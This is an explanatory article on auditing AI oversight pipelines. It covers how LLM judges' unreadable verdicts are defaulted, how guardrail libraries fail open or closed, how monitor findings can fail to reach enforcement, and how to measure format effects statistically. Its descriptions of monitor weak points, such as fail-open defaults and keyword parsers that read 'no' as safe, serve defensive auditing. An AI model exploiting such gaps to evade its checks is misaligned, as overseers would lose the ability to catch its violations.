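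A fixed default is riskier when it is one of the outcomes the study measures. Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, had language models play a repeated game in which each player chooses to cooperate or defect. After ten failed attempts to get a readable choice, the software recorded "cooperate". The researchers call this a "safe default", but they were measuring cooperation. In one set-up, the main model cooperated about 29% of the time. If 5% of its replies had failed, this rule would have raised the figure to about 33%, and the other players would have responded to the invented choices in the next round.

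Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues saw no parsing failures from the main model, so its results are unaffected. But they also compared it with eight other models and report that formatting errors were most common in the first round. If any model used up its ten attempts there, it would have looked more cooperative at the start than it was. These models were players, not judges, but a monitor with a fixed default of "safe" would understate violations in the same way.

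Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman (2026), in *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model*, were more careful in interpreting missing answers. They had Mistral 7B translate operators' requests into proposed changes to industrial machines. Of the 132 requests they had labelled hazardous, 123 produced a proposed change, one an explicit refusal, three a readable reply with no change, and five an unreadable reply. The researchers counted the unreadable replies as producing no change, but not as refusals.

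All five unreadable replies came from the 35 requests for a value outside the machine's permitted range. The other 30 all produced a proposed change. Counting unreadable replies as refusals would have given the model a 14% refusal rate on these requests, although it had not explicitly refused any.

In a second test, models had to allow or deny commands whose safety depended on the machine's current state. Qwen 2.5 14B reached no majority verdict on 37 of 50 cases when it had the safety rules but not the state. Taukoor and colleagues counted those cases as wrong, so its accuracy was 12%. It would have been 46% if they had excluded them.

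The researchers do not interpret the 37 cases without a verdict as sensible caution, because the prompt offered no option to defer and a missing verdict could also come from a formatting failure or a tie between repeated runs. The model did lack the information it needed, and some of the saved replies mention missing values. But when the researchers raised the length limit from 256 to 1,024 tokens, every case got a verdict. This suggests that many of the original replies had hit the length limit, although the second run also used fewer repeats.

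### Defaults in software libraries

By default, Inspect AI, an evaluation framework from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), treats unreadable output differently depending on which model produced it. According to UK AISI's *Scoring Policy*, an unreadable answer from the tested model counts as incorrect, while an unreadable grade from the judge makes the case "unscored", and Inspect leaves it out of the average. A run stops at the first error by default. If the developer has set it to continue, Inspect reports an accuracy of 50% for a run with one right answer, one wrong answer, one scoring error and one unreadable grade.

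Dropping cases where the judge's grade is unreadable avoids blaming the tested model for the judge's formatting, but it can still bias the result. Inspect reports how many cases it left unscored, but this count can miss failures when a run repeats each question. If one attempt at a question gets a correct grade and another gets an unreadable one, the default averaging gives the question full marks and reports no unscored cases. The unreadable grade appears only in the record of the individual attempts.

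Inspect is stricter with panels of judges. UK AISI's *Model Grading* explains that a grade wins only if more than half of the whole panel returns it, and that a judge with no readable grade still counts towards the panel's size. If one of three judges gives no readable grade, the other two must agree, or the case goes unscored.

An evaluation can leave a case unscored, but a library that checks live traffic has to allow or block each request, even when a check fails to run. The OpenAI Guardrails library allows the request by default. According to OpenAI's *Quickstart*, the library reports that the failed check was not triggered, and the application continues. The guide gives an invalid model name as an example of such a failure, so a typo in a configuration file could disable a check on every request while the application keeps running.

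OpenAI calls this default "Fail-Safe", though in engineering the term usually means the opposite. A fail-safe train brake, for example, stops the train when the brake loses pressure. The alternative setting, "Fail-Secure", raises an error instead. It fails closed only if the developer's own code stops the action when it receives the error.

Failing open is less dangerous if the record shows that it happened. A similar library from the security company Mend has the same default, but Mend's guide to error handling describes a separate field, `execution_failed`, which is true when a check did not run. This lets a developer tell whether content passed a check or was never checked.

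Google made the opposite choice for a product that handles customer conversations. The `fail_open` setting in Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise for Customer Experience V1 API* is false by default, so an error in the judging model blocks the conversation. A developer who moves a monitor between OpenAI's library and Google's API would reverse what happens when the judge is unavailable unless they also changed the setting.

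NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails mostly fails closed. One parser described in NVIDIA's *nemoguardrails.llm.output_parsers* returns "harmful" if it can't read the verdict. According to NVIDIA's *Content Safety*, a judge that reasons before answering may use up its length limit, which is 1,024 tokens by default. The library then logs a warning and continues with an empty reply, which the parser "typically treats as unsafe". If the call to a model fails altogether, the library returns the message "Internal server error." by default.

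A system that fails closed blocks content when it has no verdict, so a technical fault can look like strictness. If the length limit is too low, users see blocked content, and the warning in the log is the only sign that the judge never reached a verdict.

A default also applies only when the software recognizes that no verdict exists. Another NeMo Guardrails parser searches the reply for keywords and treats "no" as meaning safe. If a judge wrote "There is no way to tell", the parser would treat the content as safe, and the cautious default would not apply.

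### Verdicts that never reach the decision

Even a correct and readable verdict has no effect if the software doesn't pass it on. *Monitor-Validity Failures* (Liao, 2026) confirmed 18 software faults in which evidence or a positive result did not reach the safety decision that depended on it. The faults come from 11 groups of related software projects, including agent frameworks and safety libraries.

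A faulty version of NeMo Guardrails detected forbidden text but did not block it. A developer can give the library a pattern, such as the format of a secret key, and have it block any output that matches. In the faulty version, the detector found the match and returned a result with `is_match` set to true. But the library also needed a rule, called an output mapping, to turn that result into a decision to block. That rule was missing, so the library allowed the output. NVIDIA later added the mapping, and the corrected version blocked the same text.

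The detector returned a valid answer and the application continued normally. No step had failed, so neither a better detector nor a default verdict would have prevented this. The detector was a simple pattern search, but a language model's verdict passes through the same kind of connecting code. If a judge returns `violation` and the next program blocks only on `unsafe`, the application will also continue normally.

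Liao sorts the faults into four families, according to which link broke first:

| Family | What goes wrong | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrier | The evidence is attached to a different object from the one the monitor reads | A policy checker found a forbidden tool call inside a message, but only the outer message was marked as pending, so the software discarded the finding | 5 |
| Adapter | The software doesn't turn a positive result into an action | The missing output mapping in NeMo Guardrails | 5 |
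| Authority | Two fields describe the same event, and the monitor uses the wrong one | A text field looks harmless, while a separate structured field contains the tool call | 4 |
| Surface | The framework handles a new kind of content that the monitor doesn't inspect | The software adds an image to the request after the check has run | 4 |

Fourteen of the 18 faults affected enforcement, such as blocking content or pausing an agent. Three removed evidence from the input of a verifier or safety prompt, and one kept evidence out of a monitoring log.

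To confirm each fault, Liao used a test called a canary contract. It works as follows:

1. Choose the version of the software just before a repair and the version just after it.
2. Establish from documentation, existing tests or developers' discussions that the monitor was supposed to cover this path.
3. Put a harmless marker, such as a made-up password or the name of a banned tool, only on the path that the repair changed.
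4. Check whether the monitor saw the marker.
5. If the monitor controls an action, check separately whether the action followed.

The marker must not appear anywhere else, because an older check might then detect it and make the broken path appear to work. The last two steps are separate because a monitor can pass one and fail the other, as in NeMo Guardrails, where the detector detected the marker but the block did not happen. In a comparison of five of the cases, ordinary functional tests passed despite the faults, and checking only whether the monitor detected the marker was not enough in two of them.

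The method needs repeatable results, so Liao excluded cases that depended on a model's random choices. A developer testing a pipeline with a language model as the judge can replace the judge with a fixed reply. A reply of "violation" tests whether the action stops, and an empty reply tests whether the default works as intended.

The 18 cases do not show how common such faults are. Liao selected them from public repairs, so faults that nobody has found or fixed are missing, and chose them partly because they were feasible to reproduce. The selection also excludes faults that crashed the software or made it fail closed. Liao confirmed no cases in a random batch of 55 accepted code changes. A later search of 300 recently closed proposals for code changes, with rules fixed in advance, confirmed one more case, with three still under investigation.

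It is also unclear how often an update breaks a monitor that used to work. Only nine of the 18 cases involve a path that the monitor was already supposed to cover. Eight others are gaps that appeared when a framework began supporting a new kind of content, and Liao classifies the remaining one separately. None of the tests included an earlier version in which the path still worked.

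## How to audit an oversight pipeline for these distortions

An auditor has to find out whether the pipeline recorded what the judge concluded, and whether the judge would have concluded something else without the format. The auditor can use stored records to check the first, but needs new runs on the same cases to check the second.

### What to store

For each judgment, the pipeline should store:

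- the complete prompt, including the case itself and any text that a library added
- the schema, whether software enforced it, and the name and version of that software
- the model version that the provider's server reported, with the date and the settings for randomness, thinking and length
- the raw reply from every attempt, the reason it stopped, and any error message that the software sent back
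- every repair as a before-and-after difference, with the rule that made it
- the parser's version and the rule that found the verdict
- the final verdict, its source and the action that followed

The source is the step that produced the verdict: a first reply, a repair, a retry, another model, a default or a person. For the log-deletion case, part of the record might look like this:

```
{"attempts": [
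   {"raw": "{\"suspicious\": \"unclear\"}", "error": "must be true or false"},
   {"raw": "{\"suspicious\": false}", "error": null}],
 "repairs": [],
 "verdict": false,
 "source": "retry with error message"}
```

If the pipeline kept only the verdict, this case would look the same as one where the judge had found nothing suspicious.

Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) didn't keep such records for *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, and can't fully explain one of their results. They had pairs of judges debate which of two answers was better. When the small Qwen3-1.7B debated with the much stronger GLM-5.1, accuracy rose by 31.7 percentage points between the first round and the final verdict. But their software recorded "A" whenever it couldn't read a first-round verdict, so some of the gain could come from replies that became readable in later rounds. Because the software saved neither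 the raw replies nor a list of the ones it couldn't read, Yang and colleagues can't tell how much without running the experiment again. They treat the result as only suggestive.

Storing the text also makes mistakes easier to fix. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) tested whether small models give in when a user disagrees with them. The first 200 verdicts included 190 "correct" and no "incorrect", which would have given a 1.5-billion-parameter model a perfect score on trivia questions. The parser had searched for CORRECT first and found it inside INCORRECT. Because the researchers had saved the transcripts, they only had to repeat the grading. An auditor should look for implausible totals like these before starting new runs.

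### Replaying the same cases

The next step is to run a fixed set of cases through the judge under the three conditions used in *Repair, Not Improvement*: free replies, length-limited replies and enforced replies. The length limit should match the space the schema allows, so that the length-limited run separates the effect of less space from the effect of the mask.

All three runs should use the same prompt. Any format instruction is then present in each of them, so measuring its effect takes a fourth run without it. That run must keep the same labels with the same meanings. An early version of *JudgeSense* included a prompt that swapped the meanings of yes and no, which inflated the measured disagreement for every judge. The researchers later withdrew that version.

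A random sample of ordinary actions would contain few doubtful cases, where the format is most likely to matter. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), 60 judge designs marked the same 600 answers right or wrong, and all agreed on 429. To include enough doubtful cases, Weng, Feng and Xie chose 150 clear and 150 ambiguous agent records for *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), from a benchmark where only about 10% are ambiguous. They called a record ambiguous if people reached different verdicts under a strict and a lenient standard.

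A sample split evenly between clear and ambiguous cases needs reweighting before anyone quotes an overall rate from it. If 90% of the benchmark's cases are clear, and the format changed 2% of clear verdicts and 20% of ambiguous ones, the sample would show 11% changed, but the rate across the whole benchmark would be 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8%.

People should then read some of the free replies, without seeing the enforced verdicts, and record what the judge concluded: unsafe, safe, unclear or nothing. They should read every case where the verdict changed and a random sample of the rest, since the parser may have misread replies in both groups. They should not assess whether the judge was right at the same time, because they may replace the judge's conclusion with their own.

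Suppose an audit covers 500 cases, all with readable verdicts (invented figures):

| | Enforced: unsafe | Enforced: safe |
|---|---|---|
| Free: unsafe | 70 | 30 |
| Free: safe | 12 | 388 |

The judge labels 100 cases unsafe in free text and 82 with the format enforced, a net fall of 18 cases, or 3.6 percentage points. But 42 verdicts (8.4%) changed, so comparing only the two totals would miss more than half of the changes. A real table also needs rows and columns for "unclear" and unreadable replies.

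### McNemar's test

McNemar's test checks whether the changes lean in one direction. If the format had no such tendency, each of the 42 changed cases would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. The 458 unchanged cases play no part. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 30 to 12 is

p = 2 × [C(42, 0) + C(42, 1) + … + C(42, 12)] / 2⁴² ≈ 0.008,

where C(42, k) is the number of ways to choose k cases out of 42. A split this uneven would occur by chance less than once in a hundred audits.

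Having people read the replies can change this result. Suppose that in 9 of the 30 cases that moved from unsafe to safe, the free reply ended with a statement that evidence was missing, and the parser had taken "unsafe" from an earlier sentence. The split is then 21 to 12 and p rises to 0.16, so the data no longer provide good evidence that enforcement turns "unsafe" into "safe". But in those nine cases, the enforced pipeline recorded "safe" where the judge had abstained in its free reply.

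Yang and colleagues ran the test only on cases where both verdicts were readable, so that a difference in parse failures could not be mistaken for a difference in judgment. They also corrected for the number of tests, since one test in twenty falls below 0.05 by chance. Three conditions give three pairs to compare, so the Holm correction they used requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/3, or about 0.017. The 0.008 in the example meets that threshold. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* uses an extension of the test, Cochran's Q, to compare all the conditions at once.

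The test assumes the cases are independent. If 20 of the 42 changes came from one long agent run, they might all have the same cause, so the auditor should count or resample whole runs instead of single actions.

A small p-value doesn't make a change important, either. Six changes in the same direction give p = 0.03, whether the audit covered 100 cases or 10,000. When a judge nearly always repeats its verdicts, even a few changes are statistically significant, so *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) counts a judge as biased only if the effect exceeds a set minimum. GPT-4o counted as biased in 7 of 12 tests with a minimum of 2 extra changes per 100 verdicts, but in only 2 tests with a minimum of 10. An auditor should set this minimum before seeing the results, and for a monitor it should probably be lower for missed violations than for false alarms.

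### Why identical runs are needed

McNemar's test can't show whether 42 changes is a large number. A judge that is inconsistent on close cases would change some verdicts, in both directions, even if the format stayed the same. Between Yorke's first two runs of the same judge with the same prompt, 105 of about 500 outcomes changed, 56 towards one chatbot and 49 towards the other. That is about a fifth of the outcomes, but a test of direction finds no significant difference between the two counts (p is about 0.56).

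The auditor therefore has to rerun each condition unchanged. Yorke averages the percentages of verdicts that change when each condition is rerun, subtracts that average from the percentage that change between the two conditions, and calls the remainder the excess. In the example, if 5% of free verdicts and 3% of enforced verdicts changed on a rerun, the excess would be 8.4 − 4 = 4.4 points.

Both conditions need reruns because a format can change how repeatable a judge is. Yorke compared a prompt that asked GPT-4.1 to reason before its verdict with one that asked for the label alone. Outcomes differed between the prompts on 41.6% of pairs. On a rerun of the same prompt, 21.2% of outcomes changed with reasoning and 5.6% with the label alone, so the difference between prompts exceeded the average rerun rate by 28.2 points. The label-only judge called 43.5% of pairs a tie, compared with 18.5%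 for the judge that reasoned, so choosing the more repeatable prompt would have produced a judge that picks a winner much less often. The label-only prompt also dropped other instructions, such as writing a reference answer first, so the format may not explain the whole difference.

A short calculation shows what the excess measures. For a verdict with two labels, let p be the probability that the judge calls a particular case unsafe in free text, and q the probability under enforcement. Two free runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), two enforced runs with probability 2q(1 − q), and one run of each with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Subtracting the average of the first two from the third leaves

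(p − q)².

Squaring makes small shifts hard to see in the excess. If enforcement lowered the probability of "unsafe" by 10 points in every case, the flagged rate would fall by 10 points, but the excess would be only 1 point. An auditor needs the net change as well as the excess, because the net change shows such a shift but misses shifts in opposite directions that cancel out.

Too much randomness can also hide a format effect, because it pulls p and q towards each other. *JudgeSense* discarded a pilot in which a wrongly set parameter had made a judge so inconsistent that the effect disappeared. The paper draws no conclusion from a judge that agrees with itself on fewer than 90% of repeated items. Yorke's reasoning judge, at about 79%, would not meet that standard, although each of its outcomes combines two verdicts and so has more chances to change.

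Weng and colleagues used three identical runs per case, while Ayyagari recommends at least five. The share of cases where the judge's answer changes at least once grows with the number of runs, so this share is comparable only between audits that use the same number. Ayyagari also warns that a provider may return a stored answer to a repeated request, which would make the judge look more stable than it is. Adding a random string to each prompt prevents this. Runs for different conditions should alternate on the same day, so that a change on the provider's servers isn't mistaken for an effect of the format.

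Weng and colleagues' results show why the baseline matters for oversight. They reworded safety policies without changing their meaning and had judges assess the same agent records under both versions. The rewording changed up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond the rate for identical reruns. Depending on the judge, 18% to 43% of the changes under rewording were on clear cases, so doubtful cases can't explain all of the instability. The study varied the policy rather than the format, but an auditor can test format changes the same way.

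### Bounds for missing verdicts

A comparison of readable verdicts leaves out the unreadable ones. Suppose a monitor checks 1,000 actions, flags 40 and returns no readable verdict on 50. If none of the 50 deserved a flag, the flagged rate is 40/1,000, or 4.0%. If all of them did, it is 90/1,000, or 9.0%. In general, with N cases, F flags and U unread replies, the rate lies between

F/N and (F + U)/N.

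The bounds differ by U/N, the share of missing verdicts. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) traces this approach to the economist Charles Manski, who proposed it in 1989 for surveys with missing answers. Dropping the 50 cases gives 40/950, or 4.2%, which looks more precise but assumes that the unread cases resemble the others. The earlier evidence on refusals makes that a poor assumption for harmful material.

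Comparisons between two pipelines are even less certain. Suppose a second pipeline flags 45 of the same 1,000 actions and leaves 10 unread, so its rate is between 4.5% and 5.5%. That rate could be anywhere from 4.5 points below the first pipeline's to 1.5 points above it. The better way to narrow this range is to have people examine the unread cases. If they settled 40 of the first pipeline's 50, the range for its rate would shrink from 5 points to 1.

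Whether the bounds are tight enough depends on the effect being measured. *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum* (2026) studies housing recommendations by AI, and 3.1% of its 6,840 calls gave no readable output. Even worst-case values for the missing replies could shift a comparison of rents by only about $140, against a main effect of $700. *AMEL* (2026), which studies whether earlier messages sway a judge, had less robust results. About 7% of its 84,088 replies were unreadable, and the rate differed between the conditions it was comparing. Under worst-case assumptions, the direction of its main effect held, but the size did not.

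The auditor can't tell from bounds which kinds of cases failed. Finding out requires cases with known answers and a separate failure rate for each true class, because an overall rate can hide failures concentrated among violations.

It also helps to separate failures by cause, because some "unreadable" replies contain a clear answer. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (2025) found a high share of unreadable judgments from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In one, the model explained that it had too little information to call someone good or bad, which is an abstention the parser had no label for. Valid but empty JSON still counts as a failure.

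### Zhang's study of judge prompts

*How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on how a judge's set-up affects a safety benchmark. It also shows how to handle unreadable replies and how such a check can go wrong.

Six models answered the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench, a safety benchmark. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged every answer with 12 different prompts. Half of the prompts asked it to examine the answer claim by claim, and half asked for one overall assessment. Within each half, three differently worded prompts gave the judge an expert role and three didn't. All 12 used the same definition of harm and asked for JSON with a verdict and a rationale. The claim-by-claim prompts also asked for a list of claims.

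The share of DeepSeek V3's answers that the judge called harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% depending on the prompt, a difference of 24.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 20.4 to 28.7). Most of this difference came from wording alone, since the share still varied by as much as 20.1 points among three prompts with the same structure, framing and JSON fields. Using the same schema therefore doesn't guarantee the same judgments, and an auditor who compares two formats must keep every other word of the prompt the same.

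The average swing across the six models was 13.4 points, but GPT-4.1's was only 2.1. Verdicts on copyright requests swung by 39.6 points, while no other category swung by more than 5.4. People can disagree about whether a paraphrase of a protected text is harmful, so the copyright requests may be the doubtful cases. Verdicts on chemical and biological requests, where a mistake could matter far more, swung by 4.3 points.

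Yorke notes that Zhang never repeated a prompt unchanged. Run-to-run noise can hardly explain a 24-point swing, because it mostly cancels out in totals. But it could explain much of GPT-4.1's 2.1-point swing, since the gap between the highest and lowest of 12 noisy measurements is always above zero.

The wording that caused the swings is also hard to identify. One neutral system prompt contained the instruction to "evaluate AI model responses for harmful content using claim-level decomposition", and another had almost the same instruction in a different order. DeepSeek V3's harmful rate was 21.1% with the first and 35.1% with the second. The appendix prints these system prompts but only describes the messages that accompanied them, which may also have differed. This is a good reason to store the complete prompt for each judgment.

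Of the 28,812 judgments, 4.6% did not parse. The failure rate was similar for all 12 prompts, between 3.6% and 5.4%. Zhang dropped these judgments in the main analysis, then recalculated the swings with all of them counted as safe and with all of them counted as harmful. The swings, in percentage points, were:

| Model judged | Main table | Appendix: dropped | Appendix: counted as safe | Appendix: counted as harmful |
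|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 24.2 | 25.0 | 24.9 | 25.2 |
| GLM-5 | 18.6 | 6.4 | 6.7 | 10.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17.1 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 17.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 13.8 | 14.3 | 14.2 | 14.8 |
| MiniMax M2 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.0 | 8.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 5.5 |

The first two columns should be identical, because both leave out the unreadable judgments. Three rows differ by less than a point, but GLM-5's swing is 18.6 points in the main table and 6.4 in the appendix. The rates for individual prompts run from 7.9% to 26.6%, which supports the main table's figure. The appendix's average of 11.5 points agrees with the 6.4, so a typing error in one cell doesn't explain the difference. The appendix calculation probably used different data for GLM-5, so it can't show that the GLM-5 result is robust. These figures come from the April 2026 preprint, and the revised version that Springer published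 in July may have corrected them.

Zhang concludes that the main results hold under all three treatments, which is convincing for the large swings. But each treatment handles the failures in the same way for every prompt, and in the worst case unreadable judgments would count as harmful under one prompt and safe under another. If 4.6% of the judgments on DeepSeek V3 were unreadable under both of its extreme prompts, the true gap between those prompts could be from about 18 to 28 points. For GPT-4.1, the same calculation gives about −3 to +6.5 points, so even the direction of the gap is uncertain.

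The study shows that the prompts produce different judgments. Zhang says it doesn't show which prompt is right, because no person labelled the disputed answers.

### What to publish

*Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) examined how 24 papers on language-model judges reported their results. The papers differed in how they treated ties, abstentions and invalid replies, and they almost never presented the treatment as a deliberate choice.

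The choice changes the result. In their example, a person and a judge each decide whether 100 answers meet a criterion. Each marks 20 answers "cannot assess", and 10 answers get that mark from both.

| Treatment of "cannot assess" | Cases counted | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the case if either abstained | 70 | 71.4% |
| Count it as "not met" | 100 | 70.0% |
| Keep it as a third label | 100 | 60.0% |

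Rao and Callison-Burch stress that these figures measure different things. The first covers only the cases that both the judge and the person decided. The second counts doubt as a negative finding, which for a monitor would mean recording "unclear" as "no violation". The third also measures whether the judge abstains on the same cases as a person, so it is the most informative of the three for a monitor that sends unclear cases to a reviewer.

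They recommend publishing the rates of abstentions, ties and invalid replies as results in their own right, since 70% agreement means something different if the judge abstained on 40% of cases than if it abstained on 5%. Similarly, a report on Yorke's label-only judge that dropped ties would leave out more than two-fifths of the comparisons.

Rao and Callison-Burch also ask for the full table of right and wrong verdicts, because a strict judge and a lenient one can have the same scores on the usual summary measures. For example, two monitors might each check a different set of 100 actions. The first monitor catches 5 of the 10 violations in its set and raises no false alarms. The second has only 5 violations to find and catches them all, but raises 5 false alarms. Both are right 95% of the time and have the same F1 score and Cohen's kappa, two standard measures of agreement, even though the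 first monitor misses half of the violations.

For an oversight pipeline, a useful report would contain:

- the prompt, schema, parsing rule, model version and audit date, and whether software enforced the format, most of which Weng and colleagues include in a standard summary they call a Judge Card
- the number of verdicts from each source, with refusals, abstentions and parse failures counted separately
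- the full table of changes between conditions, next to the same table for unchanged reruns
- the bounds for missing verdicts, and the failure rate for each true class

Publishing the raw replies as well lets others repeat the analysis. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) released all 14,882 of its judge calls with model identifiers, random seeds and raw outputs. A company may not be able to publish raw replies about real agent logs that contain customers' data, but it could still publish the counts.

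*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* also recommends testing any new judge on a fixed set of familiar cases before using its scores. The audit cases can serve as that set, and the test is worth repeating after a change to the schema, the parser or the enforcement software.

### Costs and limits

The model calls are cheap. Running 500 cases three times under each of three conditions takes 4,500 calls, and Ayyagari's pilot studies made about 3,700 judge calls for roughly $33. Each call would cost more for a monitor that reads long agent logs, but human reading would probably still be the larger expense. Two people reading 100 replies each, at three minutes per reply, would spend ten hours in total. Deciding which verdicts were right takes longer because they have to study the evidence.

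Violations are rare, so a random sample may contain too few to show whether the format hides them. If one action in a hundred is a violation, a sample of 500 contains only about five. The auditor therefore has to add known violations, but these may be easier to recognize than real ones. Even if no verdict changes from unsafe to safe across 100 known violations, the true rate of such changes could still be as high as about 3%, at the 95% confidence level.

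A replay also stops at the recorded verdict, so checking whether that verdict then blocks the action requires a separate test, such as the canary contracts described earlier.

The free reply is only one sample of the judge's output. It depends on the wording of the prompt, it can change on a rerun, and its verdict line may contradict its own analysis, as some of the security analyses described earlier appeared to do. If the free verdict is "unsafe" and the enforced one is "safe", the audit has found that the format matters in that case, but someone still has to look at what the agent did to determine which verdict is correct.
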